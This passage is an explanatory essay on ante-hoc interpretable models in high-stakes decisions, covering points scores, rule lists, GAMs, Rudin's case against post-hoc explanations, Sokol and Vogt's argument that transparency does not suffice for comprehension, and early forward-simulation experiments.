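# Do People Understand Transparent Models? Ante-hoc Interpretability in High-stakes Decisions

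## Transparent models and what it means to understand one

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case, called features, to estimate an outcome that is not yet known, such as whether a patient will develop a disease, a borrower will repay a loan, or the police will rearrest a released prisoner. In machine learning, a program fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes. These cases often come as tabular data, a table with one row per case and one column per feature.

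A model is ante-hoc interpretable when its developers build it so that its own structure explains its predictions. Many researchers recommend such models for medicine, credit and criminal justice, where a wrong prediction can harm somebody's health or take away their liberty. These models are transparent, meaning that people can inspect their inputs, parameters and calculation. Some are small or regular enough to print in full. Whether anybody understands them is a separate question that depends on the reader as well as the model. A model is comprehensible to a person who can draw correct conclusions from what the display shows.

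### The main kinds of transparent model

The simplest kind of transparent model is the points score. An invented score for disease risk might give 2 points for age 65 or over, 1 for smoking and 3 for high blood glucose, and label anyone with 4 or more points "high risk". Physicians have written hundreds of such scores by hand, and algorithms now produce them too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) prints a five-line score that a program called RiskSLIM fitted to criminal records. For example, a person gets a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older. A total of 1 corresponds to a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 to 95.3%.

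A decision tree is a branching chart of questions. The reader starts at the top, or root, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the case determines the prediction. The complete rule list in Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences, and predicts no arrest for everybody else.

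Linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_px_p$$

Logistic regression puts the same sum through an S-shaped function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, to get a probability between 0 and 1. A points score is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. Rudin's recidivism score is also a logistic regression, because subtracting 1 from the total and applying that function gives the printed percentages.

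A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the addition and drops the fixed weights:

$$s = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The program learns each $f_j$, the shape function of feature $j$, from the data, and the reader can see it as a curve on a chart. Risk might stay flat until age 50 and climb steeply after 70, which a single weight per year of age could not express. Some GAMs add a few terms for pairs of features, which appear as contour plots.

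### Explaining a black box afterwards

The opposite of all these is a black box, a model whose workings are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. A large neural network is a black box even if its owner publishes every number in it, and so is a ten-line points score if the company that sells it refuses to disclose it. To describe such a model, developers run a separate procedure after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Two common procedures are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features, giving each a number for its contribution. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, records the black box's output for each, and fits a small linear model to those results.

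These summaries lose much of the model's behavior. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) turned each kind of explanation into one curve per feature, added up the curves, and compared the total with the black box's output on unseen cases. The study covered 13 real datasets and four families of black box. It scored the match by R², where a perfect copy gets 1 and always guessing the black box's average output gets 0. SHAP reached 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Part of LIME's deficit came from the scale of its curves. When the researchers used regression to rescale the curves, LIME rose to 0.76 and SHAP to 0.82. Averaging explanations into curves was also the researchers' own step, so an individual SHAP explanation may contain detail that the test discards. Even so, a reader who treated the summary as the model would often be wrong about what the model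 does.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues in a May 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article that this kind of loss is unavoidable in principle. If a post-hoc explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be equivalent to the black box and the original would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases, and nothing indicates which cases those are.

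Even a copy that makes the same predictions as the original model can rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a copy can use race to imitate a model that never takes race as an input. Rudin argues that the linear model therefore cannot show whether COMPAS depends on race, but she does not claim to have ruled it out.

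Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes must predict better than transparent models, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. People put up with black boxes because they expect better predictions. The rule list above uses age, sex and prior offences, and it is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and fitting again. She also offers a theoretical argument, which she presents as a conjecture. Limited data usually leave many different models about equally accurate, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one.

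Later comparisons support a slightly weaker claim. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Selbæk and Hammer's black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM and 0.883 for a plain linear model. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a newer generation of GAMs, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, read the results as strong evidence against a trade-off. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 tabular datasets, supports the opposite view. Its leaders are all black boxes: neural networks and boosted trees (sums of very many small trees), with several fitted versions of a model averaged together, and, on small datasets, a pretrained network. Transparent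 models therefore seem to lose little accuracy on ordinary tables, but we can't assume they lose none. Whether a 0.017 difference in AUC matters depends on how much harm a missed case does.

Rudin declines to define interpretability once and for all. For her, a model is interpretable when its form obeys constraints that suit the domain. With patient records that may mean using few features. In lending it could mean that an extra missed payment may never lower the predicted risk. For photographs, where a small number of pixels means nothing, she points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples. The constraints cost effort. To find a good rule list, for instance, a program searches for the list that minimizes

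$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this are hard in the worst case, but the program that produced Rudin's rule list finished in under a minute.

Part of Rudin's argument is about the people who use these models. She suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and writes that a transparent model would let them see the omission directly. Long, secret questionnaires also make data-entry errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of 130 entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one. A short printed score would help with both problems, provided that the judge reads it and interprets it correctly. Whether judges do so is an empirical question,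 which Sokol and Vogt (2023) set out to examine in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*.

### Who has to understand the model

Judges are not the only people who need to understand a model. A developer wants to find mistakes in the data and the model before release, understands the math, and may have days to work on it. A doctor or loan officer has one case at hand, perhaps a few minutes, and facts that the model never received. The patient, applicant or defendant often has no training in statistics and wants to know the reason for the decision and how to contest it. A regulator cares more about how the model treats groups of people than about any single case.

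One display is unlikely to serve all of them. Rudin describes a credit model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, but the lender need show a refused applicant only one that applied. That may be enough for the applicant, but it would be of little use to a regulator checking for discrimination. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge the relevance of an interpretation relative to its human audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, hypothesize that people's needs depend on how much time they have, how expert they are, and whether they want the general pattern or the reason for one decision.

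### Lipton's three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for repeatedly calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three senses of transparency. Simulatability applies to the whole model, and means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability applies to the model's parts, and means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

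Anyone who can do sums up to 6 can simulate the invented points score, and each of its lines makes sense separately. But no family of models always meets these criteria. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many features, or a deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A tree with a thousand end points may need only ten questions for any single patient, so a person can easily trace one prediction without understanding the whole tree.

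Decomposability breaks down in other ways. A weight tells the reader little if engineers have built the feature from dozens of others. Even the weight on an ordinary feature can change meaning depending on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Billa and colleagues classify linear models and GAMs under decomposability and trees under simulatability, which is sensible as a first sorting. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the pairwise shape functions of popular GAMs are in practice so irregular that a practitioner cannot check them against domain knowledge.

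A broad survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the three senses as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too strong, because if the features of the points score were renamed A, B and C, people could still compute the total without knowing what any line means. Anyone designing a test of understanding therefore has to decide whether to measure the ability to run a model or knowledge of what it is about.

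### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by how close they are to real use. In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and researchers check whether the diagnoses improve. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simplified task, such as working out what a small model will predict. These tests cost less, and researchers can recruit more people and control the difficulty. In a functionally-grounded test, there are no human subjects. Researchers compute a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of end points in a decision tree, and treat a tree with fewer end points as more interpretable.

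Each kind of evaluation has an obvious weakness. If doctors do no better with a transparent model, they may have misunderstood it, but they may equally have been rushed or acted out of habit. If students recruited online can follow a toy model, a nurse at the end of a shift may still be unable to follow a real one. A proxy is only as good as the human experiments behind it, which is why Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for model classes that somebody has already tested on people. Researchers have often skipped that step, declaring a class of models interpretable because it looks interpretable and then optimizing within it. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, using sparsity and tree size as stand-ins for interpretability because, they explain, human judgements do not scale to a comparison of that size. That is reasonable for a benchmark of accuracy,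 but it leaves comprehension unmeasured.

### Five tests on one points score

The invented score uses three yes-or-no features, so a patient can have one of only eight combinations. This makes it easier to see what a test with people can measure.

| Age 65 or over | Smoker | High glucose | Points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | low |
| no | yes | no | 1 | low |
| yes | no | no | 2 | low |
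| yes | yes | no | 3 | low |
| no | no | yes | 3 | low |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | high |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | high |
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | high |

The basic test of understanding is to predict the model's output. A 70-year-old smoker with normal glucose gets 2 + 1 = 3 points, so the label is "low risk". Doshi-Velez and Kim call this task forward simulation, and it tests Lipton's simulatability with an actual person. It has no fixed protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while other researchers measure how far a person's estimate is from the true output.

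The next question is what change would alter the label. For the same patient, only high glucose would. For a 70-year-old smoker who already has high glucose, giving up smoking lowers the total from 6 to 5 and leaves the label unchanged, while normal glucose would lower it to 3 and change the label. A reader can add the points correctly and still miss that nobody with normal glucose can reach "high risk", and that everybody with high glucose and at least one other feature does. The 2 points for age and the 1 point for smoking therefore have the same effect on the label.

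An experimenter who asks people which feature mattered has to define "mattered" before marking the answers. For the patient with 6 points, the answer is glucose, which brings the most points and is the only feature whose removal changes the label. For a 50-year-old smoker with high glucose, glucose still brings more points, but removing either feature changes the label. A known problem with decision trees is that people tend to name the feature at the root, which, as Sokol and Vogt note, is not necessarily the most important one.

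Giving up smoking would lower the total by a point, but the score does not show whether it would prevent the disease. A score like this records only that smokers among the past cases had the disease more often, and Rudin warns that the importance of a variable in a purely predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship. Doctors may have excellent evidence from elsewhere that smoking causes the disease, but the score adds none. Researchers call this unspecified information, meaning something that a faithful explanation leaves open but readers may believe it settles. Treating such an association as causal can be dangerous. Lipton recounts a model of death from pneumonia, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care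 urgently would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive.

Finally, error detection means noticing that a particular prediction is wrong and departing from it. Suppose a patient is 64, has smoked for 45 years, has glucose just under the cut-off, and has two siblings with the disease. The score gives 1 point and the label "low risk". A careful nurse would hesitate, since two features are just below their thresholds and family history is not an input. A person can simulate the score perfectly and still follow it when it is wrong, which is overreliance. To avoid this, the nurse needs to know both how the score works and something about the disease that it leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention better identification of errors as an outcome to measure in real applications, with real users.

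### Why self-rated understanding is a different measure

Researchers can also ask people how well they understood a model, or which of two explanations they find better. Doshi-Velez and Kim include the second question among their tasks for lay people, as a basic check that an explanation looks reasonable. The answers are easy to collect and have some value, since a doctor who feels they don't understand a model may well not use it.

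In the five tests, a researcher compares what a person says with a fact about the score or the patient. A rating of clarity reports how the person feels, so it can't be marked right or wrong. A tidy layout or familiar words could raise the rating while the person's conclusions stay wrong. Somebody could give the points score the top rating for clarity and still call the 70-year-old smoker high risk because two of the three boxes are ticked. Ratings are also a poor target for developers. Lipton cautions that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy subjective demands may end up, deliberately or not, with ones that are plausible but misleading.

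## The argument that transparency is necessary but not sufficient

Rudin's case for interpretable models assumes that people can understand a model once they can inspect it. Sokol and Vogt, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, argue that developers cannot take this for granted. They ran no experiment of their own for the paper, a short position piece for a 2023 workshop on interpretable machine learning in healthcare. Their main evidence about real readers is another team's finding that people tend to overrate the root feature of a decision tree, and the rest of their argument is conceptual.

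### Two meanings of "ante-hoc interpretable"

Some models count as black boxes because they are too complicated to understand, but people differ in what they can follow. Sokol and Vogt therefore place models on a spectrum of opaqueness instead of dividing them into readable and unreadable ones. A model's position on the spectrum depends on who is looking at it.

The paper next distinguishes two ways researchers use the phrase "ante-hoc interpretable". Rudin uses it to mean that the model's form obeys constraints from its domain. A credit model in which a missed payment can never lower the predicted risk might qualify even if it had hundreds of terms. Other researchers mean that the model is inherently transparent, so that a person can look at its structure and see how it works. A ten-question decision tree would qualify in this sense even if one of its branches made no sense to a banker.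 In Lipton's terms, Rudin's sense requires decomposability and algorithmic transparency but not simulatability.

Both usages assume that someone is examining the model. Checking that a credit model respects the right constraints requires an engineer who knows machine learning and an expert who knows lending. Writers who call a model inherently transparent also have a reader in mind, but they usually either don't specify who that is or assume the reader has the relevant training. A model can therefore meet either standard and still be unintelligible to a nurse or a loan applicant.

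Ante-hoc models even have a disadvantage here, because the model is its own explanation and the reader gets whatever form it has. A developer who explains a black box afterwards can choose the kind of explanation, the medium and the level of detail to suit the audience. Sokol and Vogt still think that models with domain constraints suit high-stakes uses best, and they accept Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. But they object that this standard leaves out most of the people the model affects.

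### The formula

The paper's central idea is a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as insights that lead to understanding. The 2023 paper gives the definition as

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Context})$$

The vertical bar means "given", as in a conditional probability, but the terms are not numbers. The formula is shorthand for the idea that a person comes to understand a model by reasoning about what it reveals, given the situation and what the person already knows. In 2021 the last term was the reader's background knowledge, whereas "context" also covers the setting in which people use the model.

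A reader can see every weight in a small linear model and still misinterpret it. Suppose a risk model adds 0.02 for each year of age and 0.5 for smoking. A reader who compares the weights may think that smoking matters 25 times as much as age, but a 70-year-old gets 0.6 more than a 40-year-old, which is more than the whole contribution of smoking. The reader makes this mistake because they don't know that the size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. According to Sokol and Flach, understanding a linear model requires knowing whether the features are on a common scale, how correlation between features affects the weights, and what a coefficient means. A small decision tree requires less knowledge, though the reader must still know how to follow the branches and what the features stand for.

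Sokol and Vogt distinguish procedural from creative reasoning. In procedural reasoning, the reader works only with what the display provides, for instance by adding up points. Creative reasoning also requires ingenuity or outside knowledge. For example, a doctor might see that a model assigns lower risk to asthma patients and suspect that their treatment is the cause, although nothing in the model indicates this.

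The formula also allows a program to do some of the reasoning and give the reader the result. Much of the paper's later argument depends on this.

### What makes a model readable

Sokol and Vogt turn the formula into five questions: whether the model's components are transparent, how it processes information, whether a reader can understand it part by part, where the explanation comes from, and who does the reasoning.

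The question about components covers the data and features as well as the trained model and its calculation. Here the authors bring in a sparse linear model, meaning one with few terms, that takes embeddings as inputs. An embedding is a list of numbers into which a neural network converts something like a text or an image, and the individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could name. Suppose that a network converts each patient's clinical notes into 300 numbers, and that a linear model uses two of them:

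$$s = 0.4 + 1.8\,z_{17} - 0.9\,z_{203}$$

Although the two numbers and a calculator are enough to reproduce the prediction, nobody can say what $z_{17}$ is, and more reasoning hardly helps.

I would be a mistake to lean heavily on this example.

 

In their question about components, Sokol and Vogt count intelligible features as part of transparency. By that standard, the embedding model they present as inherently transparent yet uninterpretable is not transparent, so it cannot show that transparency is insufficient. It does show that a short formula may be no more readable than a long one.

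A decision tree processes information sequentially. Once a 70-year-old patient has gone down the branch for older people, nothing on the other branch affects the prediction. A neural network processes its inputs concurrently, mixing them in one layer and mixing the results again in the next, so an observer cannot follow the contribution of glucose through to the output. Concurrent processing need not make a model unreadable, though. A GAM also uses all its features at once, but each feature's curve contributes to the sum independently of the others, so a reader can isolate it.

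When a model is too large to keep in mind, people need to read it in parts. Sokol and Vogt cite a 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds seven items, give or take two, although people learn to group familiar items into larger chunks. If a GAM has 200 curves, a reader who studies only the curves for age and glucose can know exactly what those two features add to the total, but not whether the total is high, because the other 198 curves also contribute. This partial view is accurate but incomplete, and a careless reader could easily mistake it for the whole.

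### Where the explanation comes from

The large decision tree is a better example than the embedding model because every feature in it can be familiar. Nobody can understand a tree with a thousand leaves, or end points, as a whole, but a program can extract something smaller from it.

One method is to extract rules from the tree. Suppose a patient's path to a leaf labelled "high risk" has six conditions: over 40, glucose above 5.5, over 55, non-smoker, over 60, and glucose above 7. A program can merge the three conditions on age and the two on glucose, which leaves the rule "non-smokers over 60 with glucose above 7 are high risk". This rule has only three conditions and still matches the tree exactly.

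Another method is to compare adjacent leaves. If the last question on the route was whether glucose is above 7, and the answer "no" leads to a leaf labelled "low risk", the program can report that this patient would have been labelled low risk with glucose at 7 or a little below. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the output. The statement holds only for glucose between 5.5 and 7, because an earlier question on the route sends patients below 5.5 down a different branch. Comparing the two leaves doesn't show what happens on that branch, or whether changing some other feature would have had the same effect.

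Both methods are literally post-hoc, because a separate program produces the explanation after training. Yet Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply, since the program reads the explanation directly from the tree instead of building an imperfect copy. As Sokol and Vogt point out, Rudin herself notes that a transparent model can grow too large to interpret while its explanations stay small, as long as they show only the relevant fragments. Sokol and Vogt think she and others have overlooked the implication that, if a transparent model needs a program to make it readable, the timing of an explanation is a poor way to judge its quality.

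One proposal is to sort explanations by provenance and lineage instead. Provenance is the source of the information. An endogenous explanation comes directly from the model and uses its own features, which guarantees that the explanation is truthful. An exogenous explanation comes from a separate explanatory model or uses a different representation of the data. If a developer explained the embedding model by listing words from the clinical notes, the explanation would be exogenous, because words are not inputs to the linear formula. Lineage is how the information is obtained from the model. It has high translucency if the information comes from the model's structure, parameters or training data, and low translucency if it comes from changing inputs and observing outputs.

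| Explanation | Provenance | Translucency |
|---|---|---|
| A rule taken from one branch of a large tree | endogenous | high |
| A curve of the tree's prediction for one patient as age varies | endogenous | low |
| The weights of a simple model that imitates a black box | exogenous | high |

The last row shows why both terms are necessary. The imitation's weights are open to inspection, but they are not the parameters of the model it imitates. Provenance is the more useful term for deciding whether to believe an explanation, which is what people usually expect the distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc to help with.

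Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different kind of model. Grote, a philosopher, defends interpretable models in medicine, with conditions. He discusses neural networks that highlight the parts of an image a diagnosis depends on, and asks whether building the highlighting into the network's last layers, rather than placing it on top, affects how faithful it is. He calls the line between inherently interpretable models and models explained afterwards blurry, though he does not consider this a decisive argument against interpretable design.

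### Who does the reasoning

People still have to interpret a truthful explanation correctly. A person reading a short rule list does all the reasoning, whereas an explanation based on adjacent leaves of a decision tree leaves nearly all of it to the program, which presents a conclusion. Some explanations divide the reasoning between the two. For example, a program might summarize a large linear model by reporting that one feature is twice as important as another, and the reader then has to work out what "important" means and what to do about it.

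Moving work from the reader to a program opens transparent models to people without technical training. But the program then has to choose which fragment to show, a drawback that Sokol and Vogt mention only briefly. A tree with a thousand leaves supports many true counterfactuals about one refused loan, and the lender's software might show one about income and omit an equally true one about postcode. The guarantee of truthfulness covers each statement but not how the program chooses among them.

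### Is "insufficient" true by definition?

On one reading, the claim that transparency is insufficient is trivial. If comprehensibility is a relation between a model and a person, no property of the model alone can guarantee it, just as no property of a book can guarantee that a given person can read it.

Advocates of interpretable models could add that they never claimed transparency was sufficient for understanding. Rudin treats interpretability as specific to a domain. Grote describes a view on which a person with the necessary statistical or medical background should be able to grasp, with reasonable effort, how an interpretable model relates inputs to outputs. If the definition already requires background knowledge, the fact that people without it fail to understand a model is not an objection.

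There are two reasons to think the claim still has content. First, one domain can include different audiences. A constraint that makes a credit model easy for an analyst to check may do nothing for a refused applicant. Second, researchers do treat simple models as understood in practice. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) describes a prevailing opinion that linear regressions and decision trees are "tautologically" more interpretable than neural networks. It also notes that a very simple one-layer neural network is equivalent to linear regression, so the name of a model's family is little evidence of how interpretable the model is.

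Some differences in interpretability do seem to come from the models themselves. Räz's *ML interpretability* examines why linear models and decision trees are highly interpretable and how GAMs retain some interpretability. This is compatible with Sokol and Vogt's view, because one model can be harder than another for almost everybody to understand, while some people still cannot understand the easier one.

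Whether transparency is sufficient in practice depends on how actual readers interpret a model, which no definition can settle. The mistake about the root node suggests that people do misread even small trees. Those readers could see the complete model but reasoned incorrectly from it, and nothing in the display alerted them to the error. If such mistakes were very rare, transparency would be good enough in practice, though still insufficient in theory.

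*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same danger in software that detects fake reviews. Participants repeatedly described highlighted passages as opaque and seemingly arbitrary explanations, and written narratives as structured and coherent. The authors grant that the highlights correspond to the model's internals, but call the result a "transparency gloss" that can give people a false sense of understanding. This is suggestive, but the participants were reporting impressions, and a coherent narrative can mislead too. The study also concerns highlights, not a model that a person could read from end to end.

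Grote's views on patients raise a different doubt about how much the argument matters. He thinks interpreting statistical summaries or charts of a model's output is too much of a burden for patients. In his view the clinician should mediate, and consent forms can convey general information about how the model works. If he is right, patients don't need to be able to read the model as long as their doctor can read it and explain the decision. That seems reasonable for a patient with a good doctor, but it helps less where there is no mediator, or where the mediator has an interest in the decision, as a lender does. It also makes the doctor's own understanding more important, because the patient will receive any misreading as medical advice.

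### Is transparency necessary?

The claim that transparency is necessary gets less attention in the paper than the claim that it is not sufficient, and it is the weaker of the two. A black box might refuse a loan to an applicant with an income of 28,000 but accept the same application with an income of 31,000. The statement "with an income of 31,000 you would have got the loan" is then true of the model, even if nobody has examined how the model works. Sokol and Vogt concede that such counterfactuals are truthful, but object that each one gives a partial view that does not generalize to other cases unless people get enough of them and have a suitable way of reasoning about them.

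That exception is larger than it sounds. Suppose a clinic uses the invented points score with three yes-or-no features, but hides the points and shows a nurse only the label. The nurse needs eight queries to try every combination of age, smoking and glucose. She can then predict every label the score will give without having seen any of its weights.

She cannot, however, recover how the score works. It gives 2 points for age, 1 for smoking and 3 for glucose, with a cut-off of 4. A different score with 1 point for age, 1 for smoking and 2 for glucose, and a cut-off of 3, produces the same eight labels. But if the clinic raises the cut-off by one point, the original score still labels a non-smoker over 65 with high glucose "high risk", and the alternative does not.

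A person may understand both what a model does and how it does it. Sokol and Flach illustrate this distinction with a light switch. Knowing that flipping the switch turns on the bulb is functional understanding, which is enough to use the light. Structural understanding means knowing that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament, which also helps a person understand other circuits. People can gain some functional understanding of a model without transparency, but nobody can fully understand what most real models do by trying inputs, because even thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations.

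The philosopher Andrés Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a purely functional understanding is too limited to count as understanding. His example is someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming. This person knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why, because he cannot say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. To answer, he would need some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding a single outcome always requires some understanding of the system behind it, and that the same holds for a model's decisions.

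This replies to the argument from counterfactuals. Páez holds that people who change the inputs and watch the outputs have only a very weak basis for generalizing. The loan applicant who learns that 31,000 would have been enough may conclude that more income always helps, but the black box might reject the same person at 35,000. Only knowledge of how it works could rule that out in advance. The objection doesn't apply to the nurse, because her model is so small that it has only eight combinations.

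Páez supports Sokol and Vogt only in part, though. He thinks understanding a model requires grasping how it works, but he denies that this grasp must be literally true. A subway map helps passengers understand the network better by distorting distances and the position of the tunnels. In the same way, Páez argues, a simplified model that approximates a black box can help people really understand it. On this account, the reader needs something transparent, but it need not be the model that makes the decisions.

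Rudin objects that nothing indicates where an approximation is wrong. Páez answers that developers must make the approximation as faithful as possible and fully disclose its limits, so that users know where it is reliable. If developers could do this, the original model would not need to be transparent. But while passengers can check a subway map by taking the train, a refused applicant has no comparable way to find out that the approximation fails in his case. The argument for a transparent original model therefore remains strong when a decision is about one person.

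The case for requiring transparency is weaker in science. *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, argues that researchers can gain scientific insight from a model without direct access to its mechanics. Suppose a post-hoc method indicates that a diagnostic model relies on a certain protein. Researchers can treat this as a hypothesis about the disease and test it in the laboratory. If the experiment confirms it, the finding stands, even if the method described the model imperfectly. Oh limits the argument to scientific uses. It would not apply to an applicant who wants to know why a model refused him, because an experiment on the world would not tell him that.

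### Is understanding the right goal?

Other critics doubt that people should aim for interpretability at all. Maya Krishnan argues this in an article that Pedeferri (2021) summarizes in *Against Interpretability* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Krishnan complains that researchers define the central terms poorly. If a model is interpretable when people can understand it, it is still unclear whether they have to understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. Sokol and Vogt's own paper is a small example of the problem, since its title ends with "Insufficient for Comprehensibility" in one version and "Insufficient for Explainability" in the workshop's listing.

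Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. If someone asks a person why she gave an answer, even an accurate description of her neurons firing doesn't answer the question. Likewise, an account of how a network reached its output may not justify that output. This criticism applies less to transparent models, because a doctor can read a line such as "3 points for high glucose" and consider whether it is a good reason, but the model still does not supply the justification. Rudin makes the related point that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works rather than how the world works.

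Krishnan's most practical objection is that interpretability is only a means. People want it because they want models to be fair, be reliable or protect privacy, and there may be other ways to achieve those goals. Pedeferri reports that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Grote takes the same practical approach and favors interpretable models. He argues that opacity may hinder two goals in medicine, which are for models to keep working outside the conditions of their training and for doctors to make good decisions with them. He considers transparency strictly neither necessary nor sufficient for the first goal, since developers could train on larger and more varied data or remove misleading cues from it. But medical datasets are often small, privacy rules restrict sharing, and there are usually too many misleading cues to remove. He cites models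 that appeared to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, though many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Opacity makes such faults harder to find before a hospital depends on the model.

A more radical alternative is to test models as regulators test drugs, without asking how they work. Alex John London, whose position Grote discusses, would accept an opaque model if clinical trials showed that it benefits patients. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. Grote replies that a drug's effects often carry over to new settings, whereas a model may fail in another hospital in the same city because the patients or the cameras are different. A doctor also cannot tell from a trial's average result whether the prediction for a particular patient is wrong. Both replies are good reasons to want more than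 a trial, but experiments are needed to find out whether doctors would catch the wrong predictions if they could read the model.

### What the argument predicts

Sokol and Vogt decline to recommend particular answers to their five questions. They write that a prescriptive list would be "misguided or deceptive at best" because the right answers depend on the audience and the use. This is consistent with their view, but it leaves a hospital with sensible questions and no standard for judging the answers. It also makes the framework hard to refute, because one can attribute any success or failure in understanding a transparent model to the context.

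The argument can be tested, although it is not presented as a set of predictions. If it is right about how much background knowledge matters, people with different training should draw different conclusions from the same display, and a short lesson on how to read it should improve their answers. If lay people without any help did about as well as analysts, that would count against the argument.

If this argument is right, people should also do well on some tests of understanding and badly on others. Many who can work out a model's prediction will still be wrong about which feature mattered or what change would alter the result. Sokol and Flach argue that a person can follow a procedure without understanding it, just as a student can pass an exam by memorizing the answers, so they want studies to go beyond simple tasks. They also want researchers to question people about what they have understood,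 partly because people tend to believe they understand things better than they do.

The argument implies that, for large models, an exact excerpt, such as one rule from a tree, should help people more than the full display when the question is about a single case. It should help less, and may do harm, when the question is about the whole model. Size should also matter less for models that people can read in parts. For example, people should still be able to answer questions about one feature using a GAM with many curves, even when a model of similar size with complex interactions would be too large to use.

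Testing whether transparency is necessary requires a different comparison. One group would read the model, and another would see only true counterfactuals about individual decisions. Both would then predict the model's output in new cases. If the group that read the model did better, the result would support Sokol and Vogt, as well as Páez, who expects people to generalize poorly from inputs and outputs alone. If the groups did equally well, transparency would be unnecessary, at least for this kind of understanding.

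## Experiments on whether people can work out what a simple model does

The most common experiment on transparent models is forward simulation, usually with people recruited through crowdwork sites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. These experiments help clarify what "simple" means. A model may be short, familiar in form or quick to calculate, and it can have one of these properties without the others.

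### Tables, trees and rules

A developer can often write the same model in several forms. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared decision tables, trees and rules in credit scoring. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a statement agreed with the model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, summarize the results as favoring single-hit decision tables over trees and rules.

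A table is single-hit if every case fits exactly one row, as in the eight-row table for the points score, so the reader can stop after finding that row. This advantage probably shrinks as models grow, because three yes-or-no features need eight rows but ten need 1,024, unless the developer can merge some rows. The result also comes from one group of students and a problem with only two outcomes. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites Subramanian and colleagues (1992), who found that people preferred trees to tables in games.

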